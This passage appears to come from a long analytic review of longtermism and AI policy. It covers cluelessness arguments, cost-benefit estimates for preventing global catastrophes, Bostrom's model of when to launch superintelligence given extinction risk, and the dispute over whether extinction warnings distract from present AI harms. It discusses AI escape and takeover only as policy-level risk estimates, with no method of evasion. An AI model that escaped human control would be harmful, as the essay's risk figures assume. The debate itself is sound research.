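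Greaves and MacAskill suggest paying for research to find better options. Thorstad accepts that this can help if a few hours of reading would reveal the answer, but his concern is options that are much harder to find. Longtermists would reply that they have already found a good one in AI safety research. Thorstad observes that their opponents doubt both the danger and the proposed remedies, so option unawareness can't settle this dispute by itself.

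### Outcomes nobody can list

Someone who knows all her options is still clueless if she can't tell which would have the best consequences overall. In a 2016 paper, Greaves distinguished cases where we can ignore unknown effects from cases of what she calls complex cluelessness, where we have serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A driver who stops for a stranger can ignore her effect on who is born later, because she has no more reason to expect it to be good than bad. A government considering chip limits faces complex cluelessness.

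Suppose reasonable estimates of a policy's effect range from 1,000 lives lost to 2,000 saved. If officials discover that it would also save ten lives next year, the range becomes 990 lost to 2,010 saved, and they still can't tell whether the policy is good. Complex cluelessness conflicts with Thorstad's argument here, because he expects long-term effects to largely cancel out, so the ten lives saved next year could easily decide whether the policy is good.

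Other critics think the problem is worse, because people can't list the outcomes that matter most. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni set out this argument at length in 2025. Greaves and MacAskill accept that someone in the Middle Ages who cared about the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never considered how much science would matter. People today could be just as unaware of whatever will matter most to machines or their makers.

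Greaves and MacAskill reply that everyone makes decisions with a simplified picture of the world. Leaving out a possibility is like lacking any other information, and a choice can still be reasonable given what the person making it knew. People can also add a catch-all outcome, "something I haven't thought of", and give it a probability and a value.

DiGiovanni answers that nobody has a good basis for choosing that value. Suppose an AI law has a 20% chance of leading to outcomes its supporters have considered, which would save 100 lives on average, and an 80% chance of leading to something else. If the unknown outcomes are neutral, the law saves 20 lives in expectation. If they cause 30 deaths on average, the law causes four net deaths in expectation.

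He also denies that we can assume unknown benefits and harms cancel out. New technologies have often caused harms that nobody foresaw, which is a reason to expect the unknown effects of action to be bad. But people may notice the dangers of acting more readily than those of doing nothing, which is a reason to expect the opposite. Nobody knows how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Longtermists often recommend preventing extinction because it leaves later generations free to choose. DiGiovanni would ask whether a particular project makes extinction less likely. The money for OpenAI might have made the industry safer, or helped build a company that creates dangerous systems. He would also ask whether survival is good once every effect counts, including the treatment of digital minds that nobody has yet designed. The researcher Brian Tomasik is more hopeful about broad aims. He suggests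 that an altruist in 1800 could have guessed correctly that peace and good institutions would matter. He thinks these may still be among the best aims today. His example covers only two centuries, so it leaves out any later effects.

In 2025, DiGiovanni and three colleagues proposed a rule called bracketing, under which people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and compare options by the rest. A donor could then choose bednets for the malaria deaths they prevent. But the result may depend on how she divides up the consequences, and there are many ways to do that.

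Unawareness is a serious problem for anyone who wants to count every effect. It applies to bednets too, since saving a child changes the far future in ways nobody can list. So it gives no reason to prefer bednets to AI safety unless people also have a reason to set those distant effects aside.

### Whether one good option is enough

A commenter in the forum thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* objects that Thorstad has conceded too much. Anyone with money to spend could give it to the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation, which both work on asteroid threats. So if Congress had an option whose long-term benefits far outweighed everything else, nearly everyone who spends money has a similar one. Thorstad can't reply by appealing to fading, cancellation or unawareness, because he accepts that they may be largely absent from the asteroid case. A critic could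 still claim that these groups waste donations or that preventing extinction is bad.

The commenter is right about the logic, because Thorstad's definition concerns only the best available option, however many others have no lasting effect. But the conclusion also requires another donation to be worth nearly as much as the original survey. Astronomers have now found most of the large asteroids, and on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of the number of future lives, $100 spent on finding the rest saves only 0.00003 lives. Bednets would do more good unless the expected number of future lives were above about 8 × 10^16, roughly 800 times that estimate.

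Many people who control budgets also can't spend them on any cause they like. A health official with a malaria budget may choose between nets and vaccines, but she can't legally give the money to astronomers. In the earlier version of his paper, Thorstad argued that longtermism often fails in such single-cause decisions, and the commenter's reply doesn't affect that argument.

The argument works better for people spending their own money. Even someone buying breakfast cereal could choose a cheaper brand and donate the difference. Greaves and Tarsney consider whether the far future matters so much that it should determine even choices like this. Thorstad thinks that might follow if preventing a catastrophe were ten or twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) better than anything else, but is less plausible if it is only a few orders better. In any case, the same reasoning would apply to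 bednets. If they were the best use of money, shoppers should choose their cereal for the sake of global health, but only because they could donate what they saved.

AI safety is a stronger candidate for the one good option. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, it beats bednets even on the restricted estimate, but Thorstad never conceded that case. Donors can be fairly sure that finding an asteroid won't make it more dangerous, but the investment in OpenAI showed that they can't be nearly as sure their money won't make AI more dangerous.

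## Two calculations that count only people alive now

An AI catastrophe could kill people who are alive today, so part of the case for preventing one doesn't depend on counting later generations. Two calculations count only people alive now, and they support different policies. Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley conclude that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, whatever its view of the far future. Nick Bostrom calculates that people alive today might live longer on average if superintelligence were built fairly soon, even at a high risk that it would kill everyone.

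### What a government pays to save a life

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, applies the method US agencies use to decide whether a safer road is worth its cost.

Agencies begin by estimating how much people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. They use surveys, or look at how much people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. This sum is called the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

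Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take their risk estimates for the next hundred years from Toby Ord, who gives 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe that killed five billion out of nine billion people would give each person a 5 in 9 chance of dying, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years. They estimate that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

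Shulman and Thornley then list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go on preparing for pandemics, with protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. The AI measures are research on making systems do what people intend, research on how neural networks work inside, and work on rules and institutions. They assume the whole package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

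Such a reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, which are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so the calculation discounts it at 7% a year, the highest rate in the US government's guidance. That leaves $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10, or $646 billion, which is 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. Counting only those people gives a benefit of $517 billion, still more than the measures cost.

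Shulman and Thornley consider these inputs too cautious. The table shows how the result changes with larger risk reductions and less cautious values.

| Reduction in risk this decade | Value of a statistical life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | $7 million | 7% | $323 billion | 0.8 |
| 0.1 points, people alive in 2025 only | $7 million | 7% | $517 billion | 1.3 |
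| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 points (their preferred figures) | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

A ratio above one means that citizens would be willing to pay for the protection, but the money could still save more lives elsewhere. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, AI safety costs $12,500 for each living person it saves, about three times as much as bednets. About one in 25 of those people would be American, so the cost per American life is roughly $300,000 before discounting, far less than $7 million. Someone who counts only the living could therefore give her own money to bednets and still want her government to pay for AI safety.

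### Doubts about the risk estimates

On the cautious figures, the package pays for itself if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, which is only 3% of the risk Shulman and Thornley assume. Their preferred reduction of 0.5 points, however, is 27% of that risk. If the true risk were ten times lower, even a 0.1-point reduction would remove more than half of it, and a 0.5-point reduction would be impossible.

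They defend the 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains what the figure means but adds no evidence for it.

The figure for AI is the largest of the three and has the weakest support. Ord multiplies a 50% chance of human-level AGI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe, which gives 10%. Such a catastrophe could leave most people alive under permanent machine rule, yet Shulman and Thornley count the whole 10% as a chance that at least five billion people die. They also cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. But they acknowledge that in an earlier survey, small changes in question wording produced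 implausibly large changes in the answers. Thorstad would add that the usual arguments for AI catastrophe don't establish much danger.

They assume that every full-scale nuclear war would kill five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Some researchers doubt that the climate would change that much, and Shulman himself expects fewer deaths than the estimate they cite, though still billions. Experts disagree about whether particular arms-control measures would reduce the danger.

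Shulman and Thornley's timing could also be wrong, since they spread the risk evenly over the century but concede that the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics may be more than ten years away. Two omissions make their estimate too low. Ord's 3% for pandemics covers only existential catastrophes, so it leaves out any pandemic that killed five billion people but let civilisation recover. Shulman and Thornley also ignore the benefits of preventing smaller disasters.

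Those smaller disasters provide the best evidence for the pandemic measures. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes once a century, reducing the annual risk by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. AI has no comparable record of disasters from which to calculate a rate.

However, the AI measures would cost only up to $10 billion over the decade, about 3% of the package. Under the most cautious assumptions about the value of lives and the discount rate, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 1 in 65,000. A reader who thought the risk from AI was a tenth of Ord's estimate could easily accept that the spending would do this. To reject it, she would need a different reason, such as a belief that safety research achieves nothing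 or helps companies build dangerous systems sooner.

### Why they give longtermism a limited role

Shulman and Thornley object that strong longtermism would justify too much. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10^14 future people, a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk would save 100 billion lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, that reduction would be worth $700,000 trillion, or 7,000 years of the world's present output.

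A government that accepted such values would raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care and parks. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carried even a tiny risk. It might build colonies, permanently cut off from everyone else, whose residents could restart civilisation. Shulman and Thornley think such a government would lose most of its voters' support, and that imposing the policy against their wishes would be wrong.

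They claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as an approach that also counts future generations. This is plausible if cheap measures can achieve most of the reduction, because both approaches would fund those. It would be false if large reductions required very expensive measures, which might include a worldwide halt to AI development.

On this view, longtermists can still try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay for projects such as refuges, which do little for people alive today but could help civilisation to recover. The government should fund such projects to the extent that citizens agree. This allows citizens to care about posterity without caring about it as much as strong longtermists do.

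Shulman and Thornley count AI only as a danger. They mention that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures for diseases, but they don't put a value on the cures.

### Superintelligence as a risky operation

Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) centres on cures. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who will die without an operation but might also die from it.

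He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate the average life lasts another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years, or about 1,400. If launching superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97.1%.

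If the risk of immediate death were 97%, people alive now would have a 3% chance of living 1,400 more years, for an average of 42 more years each.

The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence gave people 60 more years of life instead of 40, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the threshold would be 67%.

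The limit also depends on who gets the treatment. Bostrom's averages are based on everybody getting it. If only a tenth of people received it and the rest still had 40 years, the limit would fall to 77%. If only 1% received it, the limit would be 25%, and the other 99% would be risking their lives without any benefit to themselves.

### The best time to launch

Besides launching now or never, people could wait while safety research reduced the risk, although some of them would die before the launch. To find the best launch date, Bostrom assumes that a fraction *a* = 1/40 of people die each year before the launch and a fraction *b* = 1/1,400 die each year afterwards.

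Suppose the risk of a fatal launch is now *p* and research reduces it at a continuous yearly rate *r*. Anyone alive at launch can expect (1 − p) ÷ b more years. Each year of waiting costs a × (1 − p) ÷ b of those years, because some people die first. It gains r × p ÷ b years from the lower risk, plus the year that people live while they wait. Waiting is therefore worthwhile until *p* has fallen to

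(a − b) ÷ (a + r).

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk falls to 18.6%. From a starting risk of 50%, the wait is 9.4 years. From 20%, it is eight months, and at 5% the launch should happen immediately. Bostrom calls most of the delays modest, but launching at 18.6% means nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone. If research removed half of the remaining risk each year, the launch risk would be 3.4% and the wait from 50% would be 3.9 years.

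Very slow research can also favour an early launch, because waiting then achieves little. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, people who face a 50% risk should launch at once, and those who face 80% should wait 14 years.

Bostrom then adds three cumulative refinements. The first discounts future years of life at 3% a year. The second makes each year after a successful launch twice as good as a year now. The third applies diminishing returns, so an extra year adds less to a long life than to a short one. On his main setting, doubling someone's remaining life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so risking death to double it would require at least a 60% chance of success.

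| Model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | at once | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| And life twice as good | at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | at once | 27.1 years |
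| And diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the risk remaining at launch is 19% in the basic model, 15% with discounting, 25% with a better life and 21% with diminishing returns. The refinements can therefore change the launch date by years without making the launch safe by ordinary standards.

A simplification in the model makes early launches look better than they should. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. In his model, 2.5% of people die each year, three times as many, because he spreads deaths evenly across people's lives instead of concentrating them in old age. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, using the actual death rate lowers the risk at which launching is best in the basic model from 18.6% to about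 6%. That threshold would rise again as the people alive today aged, but people who faced a 20% risk should still wait for years rather than the model's eight months.

Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of extinction, so the rate is an assumption in every version. Bostrom expects it to change over time, and thinks researchers will learn fastest in the months after they first have a working AGI, because they can then test the real system. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore that developers should reach AGI quickly and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

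### Why discounting can push either way

At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about 33 years of life now, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. A successful launch then makes the future less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable. If the only choice were to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 44%. With less to gain from success, people should wait for a safer launch.

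But waiting also postpones any improvement in the quality of life, and impatient people mind that more. If life after the launch were no better than life now, discounting would always favour a later date. Suppose instead that life became twice as good, the risk started at 50% and research removed 10% of it each year. The best wait would then be 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with 3% discounting. Discounting shortens the wait here because impatience for the better life has a larger effect than the lower value placed on extra centuries.

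### What Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom sets aside the impersonal view, along with digital minds that might matter morally and several other questions he calls "arcane". In a preface to the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had planned to analyse the impersonal view, but that the work "might never get done".

Leaving out future people changes the result a great deal. When Bostrom counted them in *Astronomical Waste*, even a tiny reduction in existential risk justified a ten-year delay. In his 2026 model, people alive today lose 22% of their chance of reaching the new era if it is delayed by ten years.

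He doesn't claim that his models settle what governments should do. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as by moving AI work into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban. In the version of his paper on his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong version he calls this plausible.

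### Objections about consent and posterity

The paper dismayed the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom with shaping his views on AI risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom can publish an argument for haste and then, if anyone complains, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis now and leaving consideration of future generations for later.

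Bostrom told critics on LessWrong that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a better view and was worth studying separately. That is a fair defence of the method, and he stated the paper's limits openly, but politicians may still remember the surgery comparison and forget the limits.

The comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient normally decides for herself whether to have the operation, but whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

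Even with majority consent, people's interests would conflict, because some have much less time left to live than others. Bostrom recognises that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to favour an early launch. In his basic model, if research removes 10% of the risk each year, someone with ten years left should accept a launch risk of 48%, and someone with 60 years left only 13%. If the risk started at 50%, the first person would wait about four months and the second almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would usually favour an earlier date. But a young majority might vote to wait, and many older people would then die before the launch.

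A commenter on LessWrong raised a different problem about distribution. If only expected years of life count, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everybody would reject that trade as monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the 97% chance that everyone dies is worse still, because in the trade the surviving 3% could have descendants.

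Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing a random group of people may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected numbers are the same. Both points are reasonable, but the more complicated models still allow launches at risks of 15% to 25%, so the objection still applies to them, though with smaller numbers.

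Several readers also said that, besides long lives for themselves, living people want their children to do well and humanity to continue. Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

Bostrom argues in his paper that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want to hurry for their grandparents'. Concern for humanity's survival doesn't cancel out, since hardly anyone wants humanity to end. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom replied that this concern belongs in an analysis of the impersonal view. He also argued that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

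His point about government spending is correct, but the wish for humanity to continue is still a preference of people alive today. One commenter suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, even that modest concern for posterity would roughly double the best wait before launch in the basic model, from 9.4 to 19.6 years, and cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

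### Where the two calculations disagree

Shulman and Thornley measure benefits by what people would pay for them, so their method can count citizens' wish for humanity to survive if they would pay for it. Bostrom measures years of life and their quality, so his method leaves that wish out.

The two calculations also compare different alternatives. Shulman and Thornley ask whether a government should pay for more protection, and they count only one benefit of that spending, a lower chance of mass death. Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence, and he assumes that success would give the average person an extra 1,360 years of life. Discounting greatly reduces this gain. At the 7% rate in Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching would fall from 97% to 26%.

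The two calculations support the same policy on safety research. In Bostrom's basic model with a starting risk of 50%, suppose better research removed half the remaining risk each year instead of a tenth. The best launch date would come five and a half years sooner, the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 3%, and average life expectancy would rise from about 910 to 1,230 years. People who want superintelligence soon therefore have a strong selfish reason to fund safety work.

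Shulman and Thornley could still disagree with Bostrom about slowing AI development. Cost-benefit analysis could support a delay if the lives it protected were worth more than the medical progress it postponed, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate that progress. Bostrom gives it enormous value and assumes in most of his models that only superintelligence can provide it. He accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from weaker AI or ordinary medicine would justify waiting longer. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If such treatments doubled the average remaining life from 40 to 80 years, the risk at which his basic model favours launching would fall from 18.6% to 10%. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait would then be 15 years instead of nine.

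## The dispute over whether distant AI risks crowd out present harms

Even someone who counts only people alive today might want governments to deal with AI's present harms first. Employers and public agencies already use AI systems that treat some people unfairly, and fraudsters use AI to make fake videos. Some critics think warnings about extinction draw attention and money away from these problems. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) made this argument in detail in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch.

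### What AlgorithmWatch accepts and rejects

Loi and colleagues take long-term risks from AI seriously. They agree that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world, and they are willing to borrow forecasting and other quantitative methods. They object to making AGI the sole focus of debate, and to strong longtermism, which they call simply "longtermism". Their own view is close to weak longtermism, so they disagree with longtermists less about whether the future matters than about how to weigh it.

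They accuse many writers on AI of technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops along a fixed path. If superintelligence is inevitable, governments can only ask how to make it safe, and nobody asks whether to build it. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. They also quote MacAskill and Moorhouse on the rapid growth of AI research effort. The objection fits Altman better than MacAskill and Moorhouse, who made their forecast conditional on companies not agreeing to slow down. Some people who fear extinction also want governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

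Loi and colleagues also accuse longtermists of false precision. Nobody can rerun history to measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the figures come from polls of experts' personal judgments. Even a 1% chance of catastrophe then seems to outweigh every present concern. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their own AI figures lack hard evidence.

But setting priorities is difficult without judging probabilities. Loi and colleagues describe a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, cooperation then breaks down, and the world can no longer deal with threats to its existence. They call this chain "comparably plausible" to a collapse caused by misaligned AI, which is itself a judgment about probabilities. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued, similarly, that harms from existing AI systems could make other existential risks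 worse.

If each of the three steps in AlgorithmWatch's chain had a 10% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 0.1% chance, the same as Greaves and MacAskill assume for a catastrophe from superintelligence. The 10% figure is invented, but a longtermist who accepted it would have a reason to fund human rights work. She would value that work mainly for its effect on survival, though, while Loi and colleagues think rights matter in themselves.

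Loi and colleagues' last objection is that a policy of preventing extinction is less politically neutral than it seems. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but they argue that calculations that add up future lives leave little room for dignity or justice. On a rights-based view, a government may not violate someone's basic rights merely because the total benefit is large. They conclude that near-term and longtermist approaches will remain "structurally at odds" as long as longtermists rely on expected value. This is a fair account of the conflict with strong longtermism, but it doesn't apply to Shulman and Thornley, who recommend spending on AI safety because citizens would pay for the protection themselves.

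AlgorithmWatch would rather work on accountability for systems that people already use. It develops methods for assessing how an AI system affects fundamental rights, and it investigates data centres, algorithmic discrimination and the treatment of workers who train AI. It also found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland didn't reliably recognise and protect regional candidates.

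### Earlier criticism

The argument that distant AI risks distract from present harms became prominent in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT and a series of public warnings about extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in June of that year the computer scientist Timnit Gebru called such warnings a diversion by the same people who had put money into AI companies. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a similar editorial in the journal *Nature*, which concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

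In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to a group of movements that includes longtermism and that, in their view, has roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They urged engineers to build systems for well-defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. AlgorithmWatch shares their focus on present harms and on the power of AI companies, but it doesn't rely on their historical argument, and it accepts the moral claim that future people matter.

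### Three claims about distraction

The charge that distant AI risks crowd out present harms combines three claims that need different evidence. Critics say that talk of extinction makes the public worry less about present harms, which researchers can test by exposing people to such talk and measuring their concern. Critics also say it diverts money and legislation from those harms. Testing this requires records of budgets and laws, and an estimate of what they would have been without such talk. Finally, critics say it serves AI companies' interests. Evidence for that might come from internal messages, lobbying records or investors' reactions to warnings.

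Each claim could be true without the others. A company might attract investors by talking about extinction even if no charity lost a grant as a result. Legislators might neglect algorithmic discrimination even if the public remained as worried about it as before.

### Public concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

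Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks from AI. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

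As expected, reading headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. If the headlines distracted people from those harms, the changes should be negative. The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

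| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| June | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| May | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| May | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
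| June | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only sign of distraction was the fall in perceived impact in May. The fall did not recur in June, when more people took part and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random from each category. The published June figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a true fall as large as May's is unlikely. In February, the extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about what AI could do in the near term.

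The experiments have clear limits. Participants saw five headlines once, while newspaper readers may see such stories for years. In a newspaper, each front-page story about extinction also takes the place of another story. The rating questions let participants rate both kinds of risk highly without choosing between them. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the result as evidence against the claim that such talk distracts individuals, but leaves open how it affects funding and regulation.

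Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction from AI have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, so they have a stake in how people talk about AI. If they are right, warnings of extinction are unlikely to make most people worry less about AI's other harms.

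### Money and legislation

Public concern can stay the same while budgets change. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research, and that several governments and companies back a British programme on keeping AI systems under control. These sums are large, but they aren't evidence that anyone took the money from work on present harms. If a foundation stopped funding AI safety, it might spend the money on malaria rather than on algorithmic discrimination.

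Some funding for work on AI's present harms grew after the warnings of 2023. The Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These examples make a collapse in funding implausible, but the groups might have received more without the warnings.

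Loi and colleagues have better evidence of influence on legislators. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The fellowship gave people worried about extinction access to an important office. To show that this access diverted attention from present harms, Loi and colleagues would also need to identify a bill on those harms that Heinrich's office dropped or weakened as a result.

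Swoboda and colleagues argue that the legislative record mostly contradicts the charge that distant AI risks crowd out present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI, but the order, the bills and the veto are easy to verify.

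They are still weak evidence about what legislators would otherwise have done. California might have passed stronger laws on discrimination if its legislators hadn't spent months on the vetoed bill, or its deepfake bills may have gained support because people were already worried about AI. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, a regulator that required companies to remove biased material from their training data might do nothing to stop a system from escaping control.

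General opposition to regulation may be a greater obstacle to laws on present harms than concern about distant risks. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) describe how American policy changed in 2025, when a new executive order treated AI as a race for national leadership and regulation as a possible hindrance. A government that wants fewer rules of any kind has little reason to write new ones on either discrimination or extinction. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers and suggest interviews to find out.

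### The interests of AI companies

AlgorithmWatch thinks distant risks are convenient for companies because they don't threaten present profits. The profits continue if AI stays under control, and nobody will be left to care about them if it causes extinction. A company can also look responsible by funding safety research while avoiding questions about its current products. The writer Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and claims that warnings of extinction are a way of demanding investment, since a machine that could destroy humanity sounds important enough to deserve a large share of society's money.

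Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that "deep hype", which consists of promises so large and distant that nobody can check them, keeps investors interested for longer than an ordinary product would. In this account, frightening forecasts help as much as hopeful ones, because they let AI company leaders present themselves as humanity's guardians. One of the paper's examples is Altman, who warned the US Senate about the dangers of AI and also co-founded Worldcoin, a company that offers an identity system for a world full of AI.

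The method is to read statements and documents by people who promote AGI. This can reveal patterns in what they say, but not whether the warnings led investors to pay more or caused a law to fail. The argument also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible. If it is feasible, a warning could be both profitable and true.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also analyse texts, one from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone, wants governments to be able to halt its development. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants faster development and treats regulation as an enemy of progress. Gebru's institute, DAIR, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful technology. One text can't represent a whole camp, but the first two show that people who talk about extinction and people who invest in AI can want opposite laws, and a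 demand to halt superintelligence is hard to explain as an advertisement for it.

ChatGPT is also a simpler explanation for the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, around the time that fears of extinction spread, and they suggest that ChatGPT caused both. They add that companies in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, which a company that profited from every warning would have little reason to do.

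Warnings from inside AI companies may now hurt their business. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that they encourage politicians to pause data centre construction just when the companies need fast growth to go public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus warned that its work could pose existential risks to humanity. This warning is weak evidence of either salesmanship or sincerity, since companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits.

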